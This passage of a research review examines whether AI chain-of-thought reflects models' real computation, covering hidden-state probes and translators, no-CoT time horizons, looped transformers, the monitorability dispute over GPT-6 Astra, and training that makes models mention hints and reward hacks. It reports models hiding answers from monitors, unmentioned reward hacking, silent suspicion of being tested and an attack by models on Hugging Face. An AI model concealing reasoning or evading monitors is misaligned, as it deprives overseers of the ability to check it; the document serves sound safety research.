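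In the larger model, features picked at random often helped more than those that differed most between the two runs. In one comparison, random features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 4.3, while the top-ranked ones raised it by 1.2. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many features. But they trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, and that training doesn't ensure that a given feature number refers to the same feature in both, so it is hard to say what the patch transferred unless the features happen to match.

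Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Boppana and colleagues repeated their MMLU test on versions of R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the smallest, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning, whereas in the full 671-billion-parameter model the probe was accurate almost immediately. Tests on small models may underestimate how often larger models have an answer to the same question early in their reasoning.

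### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from hidden states

Wang, He and colleagues (October 2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried to classify individual chains of thought by faithfulness. Their method uses the Jacobian lens, which translates hidden states into vocabulary words. For each layer, the lens estimates the average effect of a small change in the hidden state on the model's last layer. It then uses the model's normal output step to find the words the state makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since improved the lens by separating out positions that add noise to this average.

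Wang and colleagues paired chains that answered the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful. They divided each chain into five parts and compared the two chains' average hidden states at every layer. The lens turned the differences into words, such as "text", "provided" and "assess" for faithful chains. They then used a simple classifier to label new chains by how strongly their hidden states matched these words, and how the match changed across layers and parts. For questions about common misconceptions, they also projected the written words into the same space. The written words and the hidden states followed more similar paths in faithful chains than in unfaithful ones, especially near the end.

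The classifier's balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test set | Hidden states from Qwen3-4B | Hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (misleading hints) | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 64.1% | 62.1% |
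| Average | 74.9% | 73.7% |

The best competing method averaged 65.5% with Qwen and 64.4% with Llama. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on one of the last four sets and applied it to another, it kept 88% to 90% of its accuracy.

However, most of these hidden states don't come from the model that wrote the chain. Ten models wrote the BonaFide chains and four wrote the others, and Wang and colleagues then ran the finished text through Qwen and Llama. Hidden states from a different model can reveal signs of unfaithfulness in the text, but not what the original model computed and left out of the chain.

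The labels also depend on the text. All the BonaFide chains follow a misleading hint, and a chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges doing so. The other four sets come from FaithCoT-Bench, where expert readers assigned the labels. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise explanations that look honest.

In *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithfulness to the model's computation from observable faithfulness, which means that the reasoning is valid, based on evidence and consistent with the answer. Their method scores chains of thought partly from hidden states, but they aim only for observable faithfulness.

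### Translating hidden states into sentences

A probe answers only the question that researchers trained it on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead produce open-ended descriptions. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One turns a hidden state into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. The measure of success is

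1 − (average squared reconstruction error / variance of the hidden states),

which is 0 for a method that always guesses the average state and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Their trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. The researchers also found cases where Claude appeared to suspect it was being tested but didn't write this. Nobody can check such a suspicion directly, but the descriptions mentioned it more often for test transcripts than for ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

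Because a language model writes these descriptions, they can be wrong in the same ways as a chain of thought. A description of a passage about a dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Researchers can use reconstruction to check a description, which they can't do for a chain of thought, but a description that scores well overall can still include a false detail.

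Researchers can also test a description by changing it. Before Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description of its hidden state included the word "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", changed related words too, and converted both the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states. When they added the difference between these two states to Claude's own hidden state, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

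By December 2026, Anthropic was using tools that translate hidden states into text as a basis for monitors of its deployed models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He thinks better tools are urgently needed because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought.

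## When must a model write its reasoning down to succeed?

A model has to write its reasoning down when a problem takes more sequential steps than its layers can perform before producing a token. The text must then carry part of the computation, so a reader can expect to find some of it there. But models became much better at working without text during 2026, so fewer problems now meet this condition.

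### Why hard tasks should leave a trace

Korbak and colleagues apply this argument to serious harms, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer undetected. They expect a model capable of this to rely on sophisticated planning, and therefore to need its chain of thought as working memory.

In another 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues likewise expect some severe harms to be too difficult for a model to cause without writing out its reasoning.

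This argument applies only to steps that a model can't do internally. For instance, the models that Bürger and colleagues tested on diagnoses needed their written reasoning, but that reasoning still left out the influence of the patient's sex.

Researchers can test whether a model needs to write out its reasoning by asking it the same questions with and without written reasoning. Suppose a model solves 5 problems out of 100 without reasoning and 90 with it. At least 85 of its correct answers depended on the extra tokens, although some may have needed only the extra positions for computation, which meaningless filler tokens would also provide.

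The result applies only to the model tested. Many models need written steps to multiply numbers with several digits, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 do not. Harder problems don't always make a model more dependent on written reasoning, because some are so hard that the model fails even with written steps.

### Hints that take work to use

A model can follow a hint such as a professor's opinion with almost no work, but METR's 2025 study also used hints that the model had to work through to get an answer. When a hint was too complex to use without written reasoning, the models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used it. METR also found that a monitor could often tell from the reasoning that a model had used a hint, even when the model didn't acknowledge it. When Emmons and colleagues made hints from earlier experiments harder to use, the models also showed their reasoning.

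These results limit what we can conclude from the low mention rates in hint tests. A model that usually doesn't mention a professor's opinion may still be unable to hide a long calculation. But a model can take a patient's sex or a user's politics into account without a long calculation, so the low rates are still a reason to worry about bias.

Emmons and colleagues also asked two Gemini models to solve difficult GPQA questions in one science while making their reasoning look as if it was about another. Neither model could evade the monitor without becoming significantly less accurate. In other tests, models learned to obscure their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor.

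OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related test of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model worked on a programming task while secretly solving a mathematics problem and hiding the numerical answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Sol almost always failed some problems that it could usually solve without the programming task. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the mathematics every time.

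OpenAI concludes that models can probably evade monitors only on harmful tasks that they can complete without a chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) disputes this, arguing that a model might need text for the innocent-looking parts of a harmful task and work out the incriminating parts internally. It compares the model to a revolutionary who can't safely write the plot in a notebook that the secret police will read, but can still use it for train schedules.

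The necessity argument shows that some of the computation must be in the text, but not that the text must reveal the computation's purpose. In the mathematics test, the monitor was looking for irrelevant mathematics, so any written step of the secret problem could expose the model. In a harmful task, however, many of the necessary steps might also belong to an ordinary task.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

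*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) measures monitorability with three kinds of test. In an intervention test, the researchers change something, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor must detect whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, the monitor must identify the steps the model took, such as which theorem it used. In an outcome-property test, the monitor must predict something about the output, such as whether the code cheats.

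The score, g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor detects by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work.

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, and that reading them works better than watching actions alone. Anthropic found that chains which left out a hint were longer than those that mentioned it. These findings are compatible because Guan and colleagues studied what happens when a model spends more effort on reasoning, while Anthropic compared chains with different contents. More reasoning can give a monitor more evidence on average, even though a long chain can still omit a hint.

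A larger model can often solve the same problem with less written reasoning than a smaller one. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model using more reasoning could perform as well as a larger model using little and be easier to monitor, though it used more computing power overall. They could also improve monitoring by asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning about them.

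OpenAI used the same kinds of test on Astra. Its chains of thought were less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths, though the gap narrowed as the chains got longer. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter chains, which often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs and are sometimes empty or nearly empty.

Chain length didn't fully explain the difference between Astra and Sol. One test added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol, even when the chains were equally long. But Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so someone reading only the chain of thought could have missed an influence that appeared in the answer.

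### How much can a model do without writing?

Researchers express no-CoT capability as a time horizon. They estimate how long people take to solve each problem, test the model without written reasoning, and fit a curve to its success rate as a function of that time. The horizon is the human solving time at which the curve passes through 50%.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this horizon on competition mathematics before Astra's release. OpenAI reports that it was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, a more than eightfold increase in one generation. AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. AISI also had little time for testing and made no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall.

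*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 37 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, puzzles and other areas. The researchers told Astra to give its answer as the first token, and it used no hidden reasoning tokens. Astra was more accurate than GPT-5.5 on 29 benchmarks and equally accurate on 4, but the size of the improvement varied widely.

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
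|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles of the same kind) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic puzzles in a grid) | 3% | 15% |

The lookup task is especially relevant because each lookup depends on the one before. Astra made no mistakes even with ten lookups in a row. Part of the improvement could come from the prompt, since the researchers used one for Astra that they hadn't used for other models, but they don't think this affects their conclusions.

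Turning the results into a single horizon is harder because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. Fitting the usual curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This reduced the estimate to 18.7 minutes. Removing the benchmarks on which Astra's performance hardly varied gave 9.2 minutes instead.

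One reader objected that the assumption of zero scores wasn't based on the model's results. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail longer ones of the same kind. They estimate that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, or between 8 minutes and 1 hour allowing for uncertainty. They had estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at 3 minutes, with an interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes. These intervals overlap, so the large gains on individual benchmarks are better evidence of progress than the ratio between the two horizons.

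The horizon isn't a point beyond which a model must write. The curve with the imaginary benchmarks is approximately

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.55),

where t is the time in minutes that a person would need. This gives 80% for problems of 1.5 minutes, 50% for 18.7 minutes and still about 34% for an hour. A monitor that relied on the model needing text for every hour-long problem would often be wrong.

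Human time is also a poor guide to how many steps a model performs in sequence. A person may spend half an hour recalling facts or checking cases that a model can process in parallel. Across the 16 benchmarks that individually gave a usable horizon, horizons ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a monitoring task. A 30-minute horizon in mathematics therefore doesn't show that Astra can plan for 30 minutes without writing.

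Commenters on the estimate disagreed about what it means for safety. One argued that a few minutes of human thought are enough to consider escaping and to choose harmless-looking actions that would help, and that a model can repeat this throughout a long task. Another thought even an hour would be too little to plan an ambitious project or get past good monitors, but worried about the trend.

Filler also helped Astra. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt raised its score on competition mathematics by 12 percentage points. A test that makes the model answer immediately may therefore underestimate what it can work out while reading or writing unrelated text.

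AISI warned in May 2026 about losing oversight of AI, and its tests of new models have since tracked the properties that make models monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Why better prediction reduces the need for text

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links no-CoT capability to how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token, before any training on reasoning. They measure its success by perplexity:

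perplexity = exp(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better prediction means lower perplexity.

OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. It also studied how well models can control the form and content of their reasoning text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can improve this control. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but takes the results as a sign that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

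Prediction plausibly has this effect because a base model has to predict each token in a single pass through its layers. To predict what follows "19 × 23 =" in a text that doesn't show the working, it has to get 437 internally. Many texts state a conclusion without the reasoning, so a model can lower its perplexity by learning to work out such conclusions before it writes them.

In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also argues that improving perplexity reliably increases what models can do without verbalising their reasoning, and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship between its models' perplexity and their no-CoT horizons. Perplexity often changes along with model size and depth, so a correlation across models can't fully separate their effects. But developers pursue lower perplexity, larger size and greater depth because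 all three make models more capable, so monitorability may decline whichever is responsible.

In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the company's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing". He points to better pretraining and to models' growing skill at manipulating their own reasoning. He adds that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning.

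### How a looped transformer works

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, uses some of its layers more than once, so it performs more steps before each token. For example, a 40-layer model that used its middle 32 layers twice would perform 72 layer steps before each token instead of 40.

1. The model turns a token into a hidden state, and the first 4 layers revise it.
2. The next 32 layers revise the result.
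3. The hidden state goes back to the first of those 32 layers, and they all process it again with the same weights. This time they start from a state that already contains the results of the first pass.
4. The last 4 layers process the result, and the model chooses a token as usual.

The model has the weights of 40 layers but runs 4 + 2 × 32 + 4 = 72 layers in sequence. In general, with *a* layers before the loop, *b* inside it and *c* after it, *r* passes give a depth of *a* + *r* × *b* + *c*.

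The loop weakens the necessity argument because a late result can return to an earlier layer without becoming a token. The 61-layer model in the earlier example had too few layers left for its next step, but if it ran through its layers a second time, it could complete that step without writing anything. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, writes that looping is commercially appealing because it gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model.

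"Neuralese" is reasoning that a model does in hidden states instead of readable language. A looped model with a few passes is still far from reasoning entirely this way. The invented model has to choose a token after its 72 layers of computation, so any longer series of steps must go through the text. If a model instead passed its final hidden state directly to the next position, it could run 72,000 layers in sequence over 1,000 positions, with no readable token in between. The necessity argument would then no longer apply to most tasks.

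### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of its development. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He understood from the report that looping was limited and that Astra still relied on its chain of thought. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, his main concern was that developers would then increase the hidden reasoning until models hardly needed text. He had helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, and the investigators had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning.

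Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitoring the chain of thought is fragile and getting harder, for reasons that he said don't depend on changes in architecture. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little reasoning in one step, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning.

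Some critics found this reassuring. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the report very bad news if true, but later wrote that the architecture was less bad than he had assumed. Another researcher had compared a small amount of looping to adding more layers, which developers have always done. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) questions whether looping is related to the rumours that Astra hides its chain of thought.

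Pachocki's figure is good evidence that Astra doesn't reason entirely in hidden states, but weaker evidence that looping has had little effect. It compares Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol, so it doesn't show how much depth OpenAI added between Sol and Astra, whose horizons differ so much. A factor of two can also matter. In experiments by He and colleagues, doubling a small model's layers from four to eight more than tripled the number of rotations it could follow without writing.

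*Astra is hard to monitor* reports a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes in mathematics, where Astra's general capability would have suggested 5 to 9, so something else must explain the difference. Looping or other changes in training could explain it. Contaminated test problems could too, in which case part of the jump in the horizon isn't real.

Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI and lead author of the 2025 paper on monitorability, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or direct training pressure on the reasoning text. *Astra is hard to monitor* calls this the worst possibility, because a developer can remove a loop but is unlikely to give up intelligence. OpenAI later found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text, which makes it plausible that looping contributed. OpenAI could find out how much by training otherwise similar models with and without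 the loop and comparing their horizons.

Outsiders can't run that comparison, and OpenAI has not published how many passes Astra makes. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report on the monitorability of their models. OpenAI does report in the system card that monitorability fell. It also promises not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but doesn't say what the limit is.

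## Can a model be trained to state what drives its answers?

As models need less written reasoning, more of what influences their answers may go unmentioned in the text. Developers could train models to mention these influences, but training needs a score, and nobody can yet compare a chain of thought with the whole computation behind it. Researchers therefore score the text by comparing it with how the model answers a changed version of the question. This has worked well for planted hints, but much less well so far for other influences.

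### Predicting the answer to a changed question

An explanation has high simulatability if it lets someone predict how the model would answer a changed version of the question. In an example from *Would this change your answer?*, a program contained the function randomNum(max, min), and the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 attempts. One explanation is that the parameter names misled it. If so, renaming the parameters a and b should prevent the error, and with those names Gemma made it only once in 30 attempts.

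The same test separates honest from invented reasons in the question about Pope Urban II. Without the professor's opinion, the model chose (A). A reader who sees "I'll go with the professor" would predict that answer, while a reader who sees the argument about trade routes would predict (C).

Models' explanations have some value by this standard even without special training. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model answered a question and explained its answer, and a second model used the explanation to predict the first model's answer to a related question. The explanations contained useful information for every model tested.

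Simulatability still tests only behaviour, so a false account of the computation can pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the 1 would correctly predict its answers to other simple sums, even though the attribution graph showed a different calculation.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts turn this test into a training objective, which they call Counterfactual Simulation Training. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, on questions with two options. They carry out the first of the method's five steps once and repeat the other four for up to six rounds.

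1. The researchers build pairs of questions. In a hint pair, the first question contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and the second is the same question without it. In a generic pair, a language model writes the second question, for instance by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different substance.
2. The model answers both questions. It answers the first question once for a hint pair and 16 times for a generic pair, writing out its reasoning each time.
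3. A second model, the simulator, reads the first question with the model's reasoning and answer, then predicts the answer to the second question. The chain of thought passes if the prediction is right. The simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning, to show whether the reasoning helped.
4. If no chain passes, an untrained copy of the model rewrites one. For a hint pair, the new version says outright that the hint influenced the answer. The copy has ten attempts to write a chain that passes.
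5. Training makes the passing chains more probable and the failing ones less probable.

Rewriting provides a good example for nearly every hint pair. Typically about 80% of the original chains pass, and 90% of the rest pass after rewriting, for a total of 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 98%.

The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −R × log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λ × R × log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε).

Here x is the first question, r⁺ and y⁺ are a passing chain and its answer, r⁻ and y⁻ are a failing chain and its answer, and p is the probability the model gives a chain and its answer. The first term shrinks as the passing chain becomes more probable, and the second as the failing chain becomes less probable. Setting λ to 0.4 gives the second term less weight, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite.

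R, the weight of the example, is 5 if the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Suppose R is 5, and the model gives the passing chain a probability of 0.2 and the failing chain 0.6. With natural logarithms, the loss is 5 × 1.61 + 0.4 × 5 × 0.92 = 9.9. If training changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.3, the loss falls to 4.2. Real chains have many tokens, so their probabilities are far smaller.

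This weighting teaches the model to follow hints as well as mention them. Without the reasoning, the simulator rarely predicts that a hint changed the answer, so the passing chains with the highest weight mostly come from cases where the model followed a hint, and training makes those chains more probable. Hase and Potts chose a value of 5 because it kept the influence of hints roughly constant in the larger models.

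### Large gains on hints, small gains elsewhere

For hint pairs, the simulator acts as a monitor that has to detect whether the hint changed the answer. Hase and Potts score it by G-mean, the square root of the g-mean² score described earlier. Suppose that a hint changed 50 out of 200 answers. The monitor detects 40 of these and correctly clears 135 of the other 150, so

G-mean = √(0.80 × 0.90) = 0.85.

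A monitor that never reported an influence would be right in 150 of the 200 cases, but its G-mean would be 0.

Training raised G-mean for gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points on MMLU exam questions and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets. (The paper's summary mislabels the 35-point gain as accuracy.) In one of those four sets, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. There, the monitor's detection rate for influenced answers rose from 12% to 87%, and it reported a false influence less than 3% of the time. A monitor given only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning text.

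| Model after training on hint pairs | Test | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU, new kinds of hint | 35% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, new kinds of hint | 35% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b, trained on MMLU | School science questions | 55% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b, trained on MMLU | Everyday moral questions | 36% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-20b, trained on MMLU | Medical exam questions | 25% | 72% |

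Instructions alone helped much less than training. The best prompt, which told Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked, raised its G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 for training. Giving gpt-oss-120b more reasoning effort made almost no difference.

Hase and Potts also tried reinforcement learning without rewriting, so the model had to produce a passing chain by itself. This took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean of 78%, compared with two hours for rewriting. On new kinds of hint, it levelled off at about 67%, while rewriting reached 81%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain from 137 words to 187, whereas the average after rewriting was 133.

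On generic pairs, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and some of that gain did not come from the reasoning. On moral and legal questions, for example, the model's answers became easier to predict even when the simulator did not see the reasoning. The reasoning became more useful on two sets, where its contribution rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other. There was no gain on MMLU.

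Part of the difficulty may be that the model's input doesn't show what it needs to explain. When Hase and Potts put the hint only in the second question, the model had to describe in advance how a hint it hadn't been shown would affect its answer, so it had to guess which hint to discuss. In a generic pair, the second question can differ from the first in even more ways.

Training also did little for hints against an option, such as a comment that marks it as incorrect. These dissuading hints changed 18% of Qwen3-235B's answers, nearly as many as the 22% that persuading hints changed. Training raised G-mean from 34% to 72% for persuading hints, but only from 53% to 57% for dissuading ones. The model had trained on the same four dissuading hints and scored perfectly on the training questions, but this did not carry over to other questions.

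### Preparing a model to mention reward hacking

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had a narrower aim in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They expected reinforcement learning to sometimes teach a model to reward hack, and wanted the model to say so when it did. They applied their method, verbalisation fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began.

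Researchers first looked for questions on which a hint changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but did not appear in its reasoning. For each question, they took the reasoning Llama had written without the hint and had Claude 4 Sonnet edit it as little as possible so that it acknowledged the hint and switched to the hinted answer. They then trained Llama on the edited reasoning. For questions where the hint had made no difference, they used the reasoning written without it, so that Llama would also learn when not to mention a hint.

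The fine-tuning used two kinds of hint. Reinforcement learning then used these and five others, and rewarded the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. As a comparison, Turpin and colleagues trained another copy of the model to ignore hints. They measured the share of all answers that were undetected reward hacks:

undetected share = (1 − mention rate) × share of answers that follow the hint.

The results below are for the five kinds of hint that the fine-tuning had not used.

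| Preparation | Mention rate before reinforcement learning | Mention rate after | Undetected hacks before | Undetected hacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Training to ignore hints | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

Training the model to ignore hints worked best until the model was rewarded for following them. All three versions of the model then followed the hints at least 99% of the time, and the version trained to ignore hints almost never mentioned them.

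The mention rate more than doubled during reinforcement learning, even though the reward did not depend on mentioning the hint. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already mentions hints can more easily learn to exploit them through its written reasoning. But by the end, the hint determined nearly every answer, so a model that always cited the hint would have correctly stated what drove its answer nearly every time.

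Checkpoints from earlier in training, when some answers still didn't follow the hint, are more informative. Balanced accuracy, which gives influenced and uninfluenced answers equal weight, was 68% before reinforcement learning and peaked at 77%. It then fell to 57%, little better than guessing, as the model came to mention the hint almost every time. The mentions also became less useful. Most early mentions gave both the hinted answer and the one the model would otherwise have chosen, but later ones typically gave only the hinted answer.

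Turpin and colleagues also tested three kinds of hint that they had left out of both the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning. For these hints, the undetected share was 15% with verbalisation fine-tuning and 63% without it.

Hase and Potts compared their method with verbalisation fine-tuning, using gpt-oss-120b on MMLU. Their method raised G-mean by 27 points, while verbalisation fine-tuning raised it by 5. Their method also trains against failing chains, including those that wrongly attribute the answer to a hint, and avoiding such errors improves G-mean. A model that always attributed its answer to the hint would have no undetected hacks by Turpin's measure, but its G-mean would be 0.

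Turpin and colleagues also see a risk in their method. Their hints were simple enough to follow without written reasoning, but a model might need to reason through a more complex hack. Training it to discuss hacks could then lead it to find some it would otherwise have missed.

Developers can also raise a model's reward by having software rewrite its prompt. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) found that when this led to frequent reward hacking, the rewritten prompt often described the hack in detail. Models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning mentioned the hack less consistently, and generally only in passing.

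### Scoring answers together

A reward model can't determine from a single response whether its explanation is true. *Truthful or Fabricated?* found that training a language model on the reward model's scores can make its explanations less faithful. In one example, the prompt includes a maths book with solutions and an instruction not to use it. The language model can copy the answer, 25, and write out the arithmetic as if it had calculated it. The paper proposes also giving the reward model the result of a counterfactual test, such as the fact that the language model gets the problem wrong without the solutions.

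Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose to make such comparisons a general part of training. In one version, training maximises

L(θ) + λ × E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)].

L(θ) is the usual objective for a model with weights θ. The model's outputs for two related prompts, x₁ and x₂, are y₁ and y₂. The function φ is 0 if the outputs are consistent and −1 if not, E averages over the model's possible outputs, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

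To apply this to a chain of thought, the researchers would change the deciding factor given in the chain. If the model wrote that it chose (C) because of trade routes, they could remove the trade routes from the passage and ask again. If the model still chose (C), its explanation would fail the test, even if nobody knew about the professor. A hint pair, by contrast, tests only the influence that the researchers thought to plant.

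But this objective might favour vague explanations, because if a chain of thought doesn't identify any factor as decisive, the researchers have no factor to change. Pres and colleagues warn more generally that a model could score well on consistency by giving overly cautious answers that never contradict each other. They recommend combining the consistency score with rewards for helpful and specific answers.

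A model can also become consistent either by saying that it defers to professors or by no longer deferring to them. Hase and Potts aim only for the first. Pres and colleagues want to use both, but they cite experiments in which consistency training made models more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with the user).

### A learned confession or a change in the process?

A model might do well on hint tests by learning to attribute its answer to a hint whenever the prompt seems to contain one. The low rates of false mentions rule this out. Before reinforcement learning, for instance, Turpin's model did not mention new kinds of hint in 97% of the cases where they had no effect. But a model could also learn to attribute its answer to the hint when the hinted answer looks weak, which requires knowledge of the subject but not of its own computation.

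The failures of Counterfactual Simulation Training fit this explanation. A model that had learned to detect what influenced its answer should be able to report hints that steered it away from an option as well as hints that steered it toward one, but the trained models failed to report the former. Training on hints also didn't improve results on generic pairs, nor did training on generic pairs improve results on hints. Hase and Potts suspect that models have trouble with negation, which could explain the first failure but not the second.

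More varied training data helps, though not necessarily by giving a model insight into itself. *Would this change your answer?* used an AI investigator to find thousands of unexpected behaviours, mostly in ordinary conversations, and to edit the prompts to find what caused those behaviours. The researchers then trained two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both models also became better at judging whether a hint had changed their answer, although their training had not targeted hints.

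A Llama model trained on the same data about the smaller Qwen model predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen itself did. The reverse experiment gave the same result. So the models seem to have learned facts that anyone could learn by studying their behaviour. When models had to explain a behaviour in their own words, their explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

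The best evidence that a trained model does more than confess comes from *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a hint, using labels based on its behaviour before this training. An extra term in the loss kept its answers close to the original ones, but some changed anyway, which made some of the labels wrong. In those cases, the model's reports matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. A model that only imitated the labels would have reported its old behaviour.

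Activation patching supported the same conclusion. When Guo and colleagues copied internal values from one prompt to another, the effects on the model's answer and on its report had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the extra term, whose reports followed the old labels more closely. They also taught the first model answers to nonsense questions without teaching it to explain them, and its reports about those answers were right 90.5% of the time.

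When the researchers made some of the labels wrong at random, the effect remained as long as about 70% of them matched the model's current behaviour, and disappeared at 60%.

These findings may be compatible with the Llama result. To say what it would answer without a hint, a model can work through the question again while ignoring the hint, which another model can't do for it. Ignoring an edit to a long program or conversation may be much harder. But *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, so the question remains open. Guo and colleagues trained each model on a single task and had it answer a follow-up question without written reasoning, so their result doesn't show that the same training would make a chain of thought faithful.

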